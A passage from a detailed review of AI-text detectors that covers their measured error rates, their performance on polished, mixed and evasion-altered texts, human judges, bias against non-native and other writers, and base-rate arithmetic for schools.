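The theory also assumes that each text comes entirely from one source. Suppose a person writes 480 of the 600 words and the model writes 120. The chance that "emphasize" appears is then about 42%, down from 93% when the model wrote everything. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) proves more generally that when some sentences in a model's text are indistinguishable from a person's, a detector needs more text as the share of such sentences grows.

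Even this calculation assumes that every sentence has one author, which is often untrue of AI-assisted writing. For Schnell's own article, for example, GPT-5.6 Pro suggested structures and drafted some portions, Schnell rewrote most sections, and a second model edited the language of some of them. Schnell points out that a detector can be very accurate under its developer's definition of AI-written text and still give the wrong answer to a teacher who uses a different definition.

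The limits apply to what anyone can infer from a finished text, so further evidence can overcome them. A teacher can ask a student to explain why the essay includes an example, or to extend the argument to a new case, and can choose each question based on the last answer. In the theory's terms, the answers can increase the distance between a student who wrote the essay and one who didn't, but can't reduce it. Saved drafts and notes also add evidence, though a determined student could fake some of them.

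## Tests of detectors on texts of known origin

Theory only sets limits on what a detector can do, so tests are needed to measure how often commercial detectors make mistakes. For human writing, researchers mostly use texts from before ChatGPT, so any text flagged as AI is an error. For AI writing, they have a model write a text on the same subject as each human text and of similar length. They then count the human texts flagged and the AI texts missed at a stated threshold. Tests on old texts can't show how a detector treats people who write today and may have picked up the models' words. The AI texts are also probably the easiest kind to catch, because the models write them from simple requests.

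### Fixing the false-positive rate first

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tests three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and RoBERTa, a free classifier that OpenAI trained on text by its early model GPT-2. The test set includes 1,992 human passages from before 2020, taken from novels, news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage. Jabarian and Imas declare no financial interest in the outcome.

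Detectors score texts on different scales, so 0.5 from one may not mean the same as 0.5 from another. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a policy cap, which is the largest share of human texts an institution is willing to flag wrongly. The institution sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and compares how much AI text each one misses. Ranges in the table span the results for the four models that wrote the AI texts.

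| Detector | Human texts flagged, threshold 0.5 (%) | AI texts missed, threshold 0.5 (%) | AI texts missed, false flags capped at 0.5% (%) | AI texts missed, false flags capped at 1% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 1.3–2.7 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.05–0.3 |
| GPTZero | 0.7 | 0.3–2.9 | 100 | 0.2–2.9 |
| Originality.ai | 0.1 | 2.7–37.3 | 0.8–23.0 | 0.4–13.7 |
| RoBERTa | 95.0 | 0.5–1.8 | over 99 | over 99 |

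RoBERTa misses little AI text at a threshold of 0.5 only because it flags nearly everything. GPTZero wrongly flagged the same 0.7% of human texts, about 14 passages, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it must have scored those texts close to the maximum. Its false positive rate can therefore fall below 0.7% only if it flags nothing, which means missing 100% of AI text. It works well when the false positive rate is capped at 1%.

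Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds that cap wrong flags on the same passages they used to count the misses. This makes every detector look better than it would on new passages, much as Mosteller and Wallace's words worked better on the papers they were chosen from. The collection is also too small to test the strictest cap they tried, 0.01%, because one wrong flag in 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%.

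Errors became more common as passages got shorter. With a threshold fitted to each genre, Pangram flagged no human novel excerpts or résumés, which averaged 967 and 790 words, but flagged 0.5% of product reviews, which averaged 80 words. GPTZero's rate rose from at most 0.5% on the longer genres to 2.4% on product reviews. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram's false-positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews and GPTZero's reached 3.3%, while Originality.ai returned no score for some of these passages. Pangram missed 22% of Claude Opus 4's very short news passages, but the rates for that genre are all multiples of one ninth, so this is probably two passages out of nine.

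### Newer models and imitations of an author

Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the versions of the three commercial detectors available in June 2026 at their default settings. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before ChatGPT's release by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a total of 297 passages from prompts of a few words, and another 297 that each imitated one of the 99 authors after the model had seen samples of that author's work.

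| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| AI from a plain request, missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI imitating an author, missed (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Only the imitations of scientists, missed (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |

Zero errors in a sample doesn't mean a rate of zero. If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of human texts, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent texts is

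(1 − *p*)ⁿ

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Zero errors in 495 passages are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or 60 honest essays in 10,000. For Pangram's clean result on 1,992 passages the limit is 0.15%. Epoch AI's passages aren't fully independent either, since each author supplied five. If a detector tends to flag all or none of a person's writing, the sample counts for little more than 99 cases, and the limit is nearer 3%.

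Of Originality.ai's 19 false flags, 16 were on fiction. In Jabarian and Imas's test, where half of the 1,992 passages came from novels published before 2000, it wrongly flagged only about two. Both the product version and the kind of fiction had changed by 2026, so a false-positive rate from one collection doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

The imitations matter more for anyone relying on a detector, because a quarter or more of the scientific ones went undetected. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed" as a miss. If it had counted "Mixed" as a catch, Pangram would have missed 6.1% of the imitations and GPTZero 8.8%. Pangram missed 20 of Gemini's 99 imitations but only 5 each of Claude's and GPT's. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) points to a possible reason. It tested six models on imitating the writers of product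 reviews, and most of the imitations were easy to tell from the real reviews. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it had copied whole sentences and phrases from the samples. If its successor did the same in Epoch AI's test, some of the missed passages contained a person's own words. This is a guess, and it wouldn't explain why science is the hardest genre for all three detectors.

AI-written text is probably hardest to detect in science because scientists' prose is close to the models'. Mathematics may be even harder. In *SnapJudge* (2026), which introduces a competing detector, Pangram 4 caught 32.4% of AI-written proofs in text extracted from PDF files. It caught 65.6% with a threshold refitted to allow 0.1% false positives.

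### Shared benchmarks and chatbots as detectors

Tests of detectors are hard to compare when they use different collections of texts, so researchers publish shared benchmarks, which are sets of labeled texts that anyone can run a detector on. RAID is one of the best known. It covers many subject areas, generating models and kinds of altered text, but it labels each document as a whole and includes no texts of mixed authorship, according to a comparison in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (Bsharat, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

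Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, pooled 24 public datasets into 36,427 documents and compared Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose models asked only to judge who wrote each document. Emi, a member of the team, works for Pangram Labs. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. This is the strongest evidence so far of a very low false-positive rate, though the team had first removed human texts of doubtful origin and all non-English texts.

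Chatbots were poor detectors until recently. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. A new model's training data may include public benchmarks, so Desai and colleagues also tested on 200 stories published or generated after the training cutoff. Accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percentage points.

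Detectors can also use dates to recognize old human texts. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text placed it before language models existed. When it used that argument on human texts that a model had rewritten, its accuracy dropped from 80.3% to 35.4%. But when the researchers replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026, at most four verdicts changed for each of Opus, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, so dates don't explain the leading models' good scores.

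Pangram's detector also came first in tests by teams with no Pangram employee. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), it averaged 98.2% accuracy across five subject areas, against 90.9% for GPTZero and 89.7% for Originality.ai, which caught more AI text but flagged more human text as AI.

A detector's average error rate hides differences between kinds of text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that an open version of Pangram mislabeled human text as AI-generated less often than the perplexity-based Binoculars on government and university websites, but more often on commercial ones. On a multilingual benchmark, Binoculars detected only 15% of the non-English AI text. The researchers therefore estimated separate error rates by language, text length and type of site before using the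 detectors for any measurements.

### Human drafts that a model has polished

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Pangram, which gave the team access to its service, and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015. After Gemini improved their prose, Pangram flagged 64.4% and GPTZero 37.6%. Those percentages are detection rates if a university forbids such rewriting and false-positive rates if it allows it.

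Karr and colleagues call these edits light, but they asked Gemini to improve the prose and make at least some changes, not just correct grammar. Their figures therefore can't show how often detectors flag a student's work that a model has only proofread. Pangram also flagged 97.4% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from the articles themselves. Rewritten and generated abstracts often got the same result, so a flag doesn't indicate how much the model did.

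Lighter edits can also change a detector's classification. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Originality.ai classified 92% of human-written Arabic articles as human, but only 12% after a model had polished them slightly while keeping the meaning.

Pangram's makers try to avoid this by treating a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, even in a set where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Because the definitions differ, they did not score Pangram on such texts. The six leading general-purpose models identified 77% to 81% of them as AI prose, compared with about 96% or more of the fully generated texts. Some of the misses would be correct under Pangram's definition.

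A score for the amount of editing suits AI-edited human texts better than a yes-or-no label. EditLens, a neural classifier that Emi helped develop, gives a score between 0 and 1. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compares it with a simple classifier that uses 14 stylometric measures, such as vocabulary variety and punctuation. Three open models edited 1,000 human texts in many ways, which gave 273,420 edited versions for analysis. The table shows the AUROC for each pair of categories, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

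| Telling apart | Stylometry | EditLens | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-generated | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human and AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AI-edited and AI-generated | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Stylometry and EditLens have complementary strengths. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than human ones. Editing by a model barely changed how varied the vocabulary was, but it sharply lowered the share of content words. Edited texts still stay close to their human originals by stylometric measures, while EditLens can detect the model's edits. EditLens caught 91% of the edited texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. That is useful for studying a large collection, but that false-positive rate is ten times the stricter cap in the table above.

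### Documents with passages by both

Bsharat and colleagues built a test for documents in which a model wrote only some of the sentences. They had models revise 15,722 human essays, news articles, government reports and abstracts in eight steps, until every sentence had been revised. They report that the intermediate versions were often harder to classify than the untouched or fully revised ones. Detectors tended to do worst at the fourth step, when half of the sentences had been revised. But the model shortened sentences at that step and polished, paraphrased or expanded them at others, so the design can't separate the effects of the amount and type of revision.

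The older open detectors failed at every step. RADAR labeled nearly everything human, so it was right about 99.9% of the human news articles but flagged only 2% of the news articles that a model had revised from beginning to end.

Commercial services also classify parts of a document. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a trial with a 2024 journal article that quotes and labels passages by ChatGPT. Pangram 4.1 rated the article 93% human and placed some of the quoted passages in segments that it classed as human with high confidence. In other trials, unchanged sentences switched categories when the text around them changed. These trials are too few to establish an error rate, but they are a reason not to treat a highlighted sentence as proof of who or what wrote it.

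*MixDetect* (2026) presents a program that scores every word for AI editing and adds up the scores. The total rose when a model edited the text further, fell when people edited AI text, and hardly changed when people edited human text, as a usable measure should. Some methods can therefore handle mixed documents in the laboratory, but the tests have not shown a false-positive rate for single sentences low enough to support an accusation.

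### Stylometry, new models and short texts

Plain stylometry lets anyone check which features led to a verdict, but it is less accurate on some newer models. When Shan and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on one model at a time, its accuracy was 92% to 99% for seven of eight open models and 79.5% for the eighth, GPT-OSS 120B. Among newer commercial models, its accuracy was 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4 mini.

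Neural classifiers can do worse on text from models they weren't trained on. A RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 output was of no use on text from 2025 models. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta* (Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya, 2025) tests a variant of Burrows's Delta that counts sequences of three items. The method sorted Russian diaries into human and generated groups without labeled examples, scoring about 0.70, where 1 is a perfect sorting and 0 is chance. A neural classifier trained for the task scored 0.28. The generated diaries came from small or old models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

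Frequent retraining seems to protect the commercial detectors, since they caught almost all the plainly generated text from the 2026 models Epoch AI tested. In one test in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1-pro was new, Pangram caught all 30 o1-pro articles and GPTZero caught 23.

Short texts are a particular problem for measures of vocabulary, because words repeat more as a text grows, whoever wrote it. In Jabarian and Imas's human passages, the share of distinct words was 0.79 in product reviews and 0.51 in the much longer novel excerpts. In GPT-4.1's counterparts, the shares were 0.86 and 0.52. Length made a far bigger difference than authorship, so a stylometric detector needs a separate baseline for each length.

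### Text altered to avoid detection

Jabarian and Imas also put the AI texts through a commercial tool sold as a way to make them undetectable. Depending on genre and model, Pangram then missed 0% to 5% of the texts, Originality.ai 2% to 21%, and GPTZero 26% to 77%. A year later, Karr and colleagues used a different tool on their AI-written abstracts, and Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96%. The detector versions and the kind of text also differed, so it isn't clear which change mattered most, but a detector that does well against one tool may do badly against another.

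Neither test measured whether the altered texts were still usable. Karr and colleagues say they did not check whether the alterations preserved the scientific meaning. Jabarian and Imas print an example in which alteration added a "recent court loss" to a news story about a vote in the North Dakota Senate.

### People as detectors

Some readers detect AI text as well as the best software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid freelancers to read 300 English articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro wrote the other half, with the same titles and similar lengths, and some of these had been altered to avoid detection. The readers received no training or feedback.

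On the first 60 articles, four people who rarely or never used models for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. Five people who often used models for writing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once, mislabeling an o1-pro article as human. Pangram caught 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones, while GPTZero caught 85.3% and wrongly flagged 0.7%.

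The majority did much better than some of its members. One reader caught 59.3% of the AI articles and none of the altered ones by o1-pro. Another, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles. In the test with articles by Claude, this reader caught 80% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. A single teacher who is confident of recognizing AI prose could be as unreliable as either reader. The majority wrongly flagged none of the human articles, but there were only 150 of them, so its true error rate on human writing could be as high as 2%.

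The inexperienced readers took unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of machine writing. The experienced ones knew which words models overuse, and also noticed formulaic structure and vague, optimistic endings. When the machine-written articles came from o1-pro, they looked more for signs of human writing, such as a reporter who keeps writing "says" where a model would vary the verb. Each reader earned $2 an article, so a panel of five cost $10. Pangram charged about two cents for a news article in Jabarian and Imas's comparison.

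## Error rates for non-native and other groups of writers

A false-positive rate is an average over many writers, so it can be low even if a detector makes most of its mistakes on one group. The main worry has been about people who write in a second language, and it began with one small test. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.ai and ZeroGPT, on two sets of human-written essays in March 2023. The first set was 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese education website. The second was 88 essays by eighth-graders in the United States, aged about 13 or 14.

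On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

### The perplexity explanation

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to perplexity, a measure of how hard text is for a language model to predict. People writing in a second language usually use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns, so their text is easier to predict, and a detector that treats predictable text as machine-written will flag it. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest.

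"GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers" (Liang et al., 2023) tested whether vocabulary explained the difference in error rates. When ChatGPT reworded the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors' average false-positive rate fell from about 61% to 12%. When it simplified the wording of the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from about 5% to 57%.

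The first result is more convincing. After a model reworded all the TOEFL essays, detectors that respond to machine involvement should have flagged more of them, but they flagged far fewer. The second result has another possible explanation, because a detector that flags an essay reworded by ChatGPT may be right. Emi (2025) criticizes Liang and colleagues for counting such texts as human in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*

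The gap between 61.3% and 5.1% is far too large to be chance, but first language may not be the whole cause. The two groups also differed in age and task, and essays on a test-preparation site may be polished model answers. Turnitin, which sells an AI detector to universities, says that all the TOEFL essays were under 150 words, and detectors make more errors on short texts, whoever writes them. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, argues that researchers look for bias only in attributes of the writer, although writing conditions can also change a detector's result.

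The detectors have changed too. Most of the seven relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) reports that Quill.org and CommonLit withdrew one of them, AI Writing Check. GPTZero and Originality.ai have since released new versions. People still cite the 61% figure without its date. A 2026 post by Do for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, uses it to advise universities on their present tools.

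### Grammar errors pull the other way

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech. They compared 450 essays by non-native speakers who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 essays by native schoolchildren, matched by length. They also compared 29 essays by proficient non-native speakers with 29 by native speakers aged 16 to 18. The table gives each group's average log-perplexity, measured with the same small model for both languages, and the share of the Czech essays that their word-count classifier wrongly flagged.

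| Writers | Log-perplexity | Wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English: TOEFL essays | 2.50 | – |
| English: American eighth-graders | 2.99 | – |
| Czech: non-native, two years or more | 3.48 | 8.7 |
| Czech: native schoolchildren | 3.19 | 6.2 |
| Czech: proficient non-native | 2.97 | 24.1 |
| Czech: native, aged 16 to 18 | 2.85 | 24.1 |

The English rows use the essays from Liang and colleagues' study and confirm that the TOEFL texts were more predictable. In Czech, the non-native essays were less predictable than the native ones. According to Al Ali and colleagues, a limited vocabulary lowers the perplexity of learners' writing, but misspelled words and wrong endings raise it, because a language model gives them little probability. Czech words take many endings, so learners have many chances to get one wrong.

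The proficient group's lower perplexity fits this account. It also suggests that learners whose grammar improves while their vocabulary stays narrow could be falsely flagged more often, though nobody has tested this directly.

Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native speakers in any of the three kinds of detector they tried: the word-count classifier, a neural classifier and a commercial multilingual service. The evidence is stronger for the larger groups, since a comparison with 29 essays on each side could miss a gap of 20 percentage points. Most of the proficient writers also spoke another Slavic language, which probably made Czech easier for them than English is for a Chinese speaker.

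### The same manuscripts before and after editing

Park and colleagues avoided comparing different groups of people by setting each text beside its own edited version. They used 135,389 manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, an English editing company, between 2018 and 2025, together with the versions its native-speaking editors sent back. Company policy forbade the editors to use AI for rewriting. One member of the team works for Wordvice. These are the shares of manuscripts from before ChatGPT that some of the 13 detectors flagged:

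| Detector | Type | Original (%) | Edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.9 | 27.3 |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| BiScope | Zero-shot | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0 | 0.1 |

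The extreme rates partly reflect the choice of cut-off. Park and colleagues converted each detector's output to a score from 0 to 1 and applied one fixed cut-off. They warn that other cut-offs would give different rates. If a detector flags everything at that cut-off, its results aren't evidence about non-native writers in particular. The collection also has no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show a gap between the two groups.

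If non-native wording triggered the false flags, editing by native speakers should have reduced them. MAGE's false-flag rate fell by more than half after editing, but the rates of Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ rose by about seven percentage points. Al Ali and colleagues' account would explain the rise, since editors remove the mistakes that make a text unpredictable. The effects also grew with the amount of editing. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of manuscripts and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth.

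All 13 detectors are publicly available, so the results don't carry over to commercial services. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written research abstracts, but it missed 27% to 45% of abstracts that a model had rewritten, depending on the field.

### English learners in American schools

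In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison than Liang and colleagues could. They ran 16 non-commercial detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. They used a regression to separate the effect of being an English learner from those of text length, perplexity, gender, race and family income.

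Most of the detectors were more likely to classify learners' essays as machine-written, but the effect was usually small. It was both statistically significant and sizeable for only four of them. A version of DeTeCtive had the largest gap in average score between learners and other students, 0.18, and its AUROC on student essays was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. Desklib, the most accurate detector with an AUROC of 0.994, had a gap of 0.001.

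Across the 16 detectors, the more accurate ones tended to show less bias (a correlation of −0.49). With so few detectors, the trend could be due to chance, but it is plausible, because a detector that picks up a real difference between human and AI text can rely less on features that also vary between groups of people.

### Can training remove the bias?

In a 2024 study, Jiang and other researchers at ETS, which runs the GRE, a graduate admissions test, trained detectors that recognized ChatGPT's answers to the test's essay questions with close to 100% accuracy. According to Emi, the study covered around 2,000 essays by non-native speakers and found no bias against them, even though the detectors used perplexity as one of their features. He infers that bias shrinks when the training data include enough non-native writing.

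The test was easy because the detectors had been trained on the same kind of essays. The researchers also didn't test any commercial service. Still, the results show that a detector can use perplexity without producing a gap like the one Liang and colleagues found, since a classifier can learn what predictable human writing looks like if its training data contain some.

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors largely pick up the same signal as likelihood scores, namely how typical a text is. Training a detector not to penalize a group that writes more typical prose would therefore also remove part of what it uses to recognize AI text.

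This matters less when the detector's scores separate human from AI text well. If nearly all human texts score far below AI texts, a cut-off between the two can keep errors close to zero for every group, even if one group scores somewhat higher than another. The argument is also weaker for detectors that respond to more than typicality. Current detectors do, if Al Ali and colleagues are right that they don't rely on perplexity.

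### What the vendors report

Turnitin first replied, The Markup reported, that its tool shouldn't be biased against non-native writers because its training data included multilingual students' writing. The company later published a test on up to 2,000 texts each from native and non-native writers, in two length bands, drawn from collections it had not used for training. The difference in error rates between the groups was not statistically significant on texts of at least 300 words. On texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger and the rates were well above the company's 1% target. Turnitin now refuses texts under 300 words.

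Emi reports error rates for the longer texts of 1.4% for non-native writers and 1.3% for native writers. If both samples had the full 2,000 texts, that is 28 errors against 26, and the true gap is probably less than one percentage point. But most of the non-native texts were short school-type writing tasks, and Turnitin says it had no comparable collection of the full-length university work that its customers mostly check.

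Emi reports that Pangram tested its detector on 25,021 texts by English learners, from four public collections that the company kept out of its training data. The detector wrongly flagged eight texts (0.032%), none of them from Liang and colleagues' TOEFL essays. GPTZero reports that its own detector classified one of those 91 essays as AI and six as "possible AI content".

Pangram probably did make errors more often on learners' writing, although Emi says that the rate of 0.032% is not significantly higher than its general rate of 0.01%. At 0.01%, Pangram would flag two or three of the 25,021 texts on average, and it would flag eight or more by chance only about once in 240 tries, assuming that the texts are independent. The errors are so rare, about one in 3,000 texts, that the difference matters little unless an institution checks a very large number of essays.

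### An independent check on admissions essays

No independent team appears to have published false-positive rates for current commercial detectors comparing non-native English writers with a matched native group. The nearest substitute is *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), for which Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran GPTZero and Pangram on the 250-to-500-word essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. About half of the applications date from before applicants could have used ChatGPT.

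In those earlier years, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, counting only high-confidence "AI" verdicts, and Pangram flagged at least one from 0.3%. Isley and colleagues report no evidence that the false-positive rate was higher for international applicants or for people who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores.

That finding appears in a footnote without the rates for each group, and it rests on few errors. With roughly 3,700 applicants in the earlier years, 0.8% is about 30 people and 0.3% is about 11. A twofold difference between groups would be hard to detect with so few errors, though a gap like the one between 61% and 5% would be obvious. GPTZero gave the team free access to its service.

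The low rates also depend on ignoring the "mixed" label, which both detectors use for texts they classify as partly AI-written. When Isley and colleagues also counted Pangram's "mixed" labels, 6% to 12% of applicants in the earlier years had at least one flagged essay. They don't report whether those errors were equally common among international and domestic applicants.

### Autistic writers and other groups

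Some autistic students and academics report that others have mistaken their writing for a chatbot's. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums of similar style. RoBERTa, OpenAI's classifier from 2019, flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of posts from the general forums as AI-generated. Posts in the autism forums were shorter on average, so the researchers repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%.

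The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to four or five posts in a thousand. Perplexity doesn't explain it, since the posts from the autism forums were slightly less predictable than the others. The forums are an imperfect guide to who is autistic, and their posts cover different subjects from the comparison posts.

The larger problem is the detector, which wrongly flagged 93% of Park and colleagues' manuscripts. Different kinds of text could explain some of the difference between that rate and the other team's 1.9%, but the two teams probably also set up the classifier or interpreted its scores differently. A gap between groups of writers measured with this tool is poor evidence about the detectors schools use now.

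Evidence on race comes mainly from Stowe and colleagues. Seven of their 16 detectors flagged essays by non-White English learners more often than other essays, while only one flagged essays by White English learners more often. This difference may partly be due to sample size, because there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, and a gap has to be larger in a small group to be statistically significant. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students and less likely to flag essays by Black students.

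Yet in a 2023 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley, Black teenagers were twice as likely as white or Latino teenagers to say that someone had falsely accused them of using AI. Stowe and colleagues' results suggest that detector errors don't explain that difference, and teachers' suspicions may matter more. Three expert readers in the same study showed no significant bias towards any group, but they were right only 45% to 53% of the time, and people who are guessing tend to treat every group alike.

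*Who Writes What* (2025) found that a writer's English proficiency and language environment consistently affected the accuracy of open detectors, while the effects of gender and academic field depended on the detector. Its texts came mostly from Asian learners of English. *BAID* (2025) covers seven attributes, including dialect, age and formality. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, *BAID* measures recall, the share of texts of a given class that a detector identifies, so its results are not directly comparable with false-positive rates.

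### Equal error rates, unequal flags

A detector can have the same error rate in every group and still flag one group more often if that group uses AI more. Isley and colleagues found at least one AI-written essay from 69.3% of international applicants in 2025, compared with 38.6% of domestic applicants. The program had banned AI, so most of these flags were correct under its rules.

Where a school or journal allows AI to correct language, flagging a text for that help would be an error. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, describe a test on letters to a dermatology journal by authors in the United States and three Asian countries. Detectors classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human. After a model polished the letters for readability, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them as AI-written, regardless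 of the authors' language background. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, object that a US affiliation doesn't reliably identify a native speaker. This weakens the comparison between the groups, but not the evidence that polishing leads to more flags. Non-native authors have more reason to use AI to correct their language, and Karr and colleagues see an added risk for English learners who use it to translate.

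False flags also depend on whose work people choose to check. Emi warns that a teacher who suspects non-native students of dishonesty may run the detector on their essays more often. If the teacher checks all of the non-native students' essays but only a quarter of other students' essays, the non-native students will receive four times as many false flags per essay written, even if the detector has the same false positive rate for both groups.

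### How much a low average can hide

Suppose a group writes a share *s* of the human texts in a test. Then

overall false-positive rate = *s* × (group's rate) + (1 − *s*) × (everyone else's rate)

The second term can't be negative, so

group's rate ≤ overall rate / *s*

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts overall, it could flag up to 20% of the texts by a group that wrote 5% of them, and every text by a group that wrote 1%. With an overall rate of 0.01%, the limits for these groups are 0.2% and 1%. A very low overall rate therefore protects small groups too, but only if the test collection includes their writing. A company that tests only on essays by fluent writers does not measure the error rate for other writers.

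Liang and colleagues' result holds for short essays and the detectors of early 2023, and nothing suggests that it applies to Pangram or GPTZero today. The size and direction of the bias in open detectors depend on the tool, so anyone who uses one has to test it on their own writers. Turnitin's false positive rate of about 1% is an average, so the rate could be much higher for a small group of writers. Turnitin's test suggests that a large gap for English learners is unlikely on longer school essays, but it doesn't cover university work or other groups. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) reports that the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales faulted a university for never considering whether Turnitin's detector was less reliable for non-native speakers.

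Pangram reports an error rate low enough to rule out a large bias against any sizeable group in its test data. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero seems to have published error rates for autistic writers or for speakers of particular dialects.

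## Detectors in use: schools, journals and conferences

A school that runs a detector on its students' essays doesn't know which ones a model wrote, so it can't count the detector's errors as researchers can with texts of known origin. It can only estimate how many flags are wrong from the detector's two error rates and the base rate, which is the share of the essays that a model wrote.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, a model wrote 1,000 of them, and the detector catches 90% of those. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 900 AI-written essays and 90 of the 9,000 that students wrote, so about one flag in eleven is wrong. With a rate of 4%, it wrongly flags 360 essays, and 29% of its flags are wrong. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of AI texts the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

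share of flags that are wrong = *f* × (1 − *b*) / (*f* × (1 − *b*) + *c* × *b*)

When fewer students use a model, the correct flags dwindle but the wrong ones don't:

| AI-written essays in 10,000 | Correct flags | Flags that are wrong, *f* = 0.01% | Flags that are wrong, *f* = 1% | Flags that are wrong, *f* = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.01% | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
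| 100 | 90 | 1.1% | 52.4% | 81.5% |

If a model wrote only one essay in a hundred, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays would be wrong in more than half of its flags. Pangram reports a rate of 0.01% for its own detector, and at that rate nearly all flags would be right.

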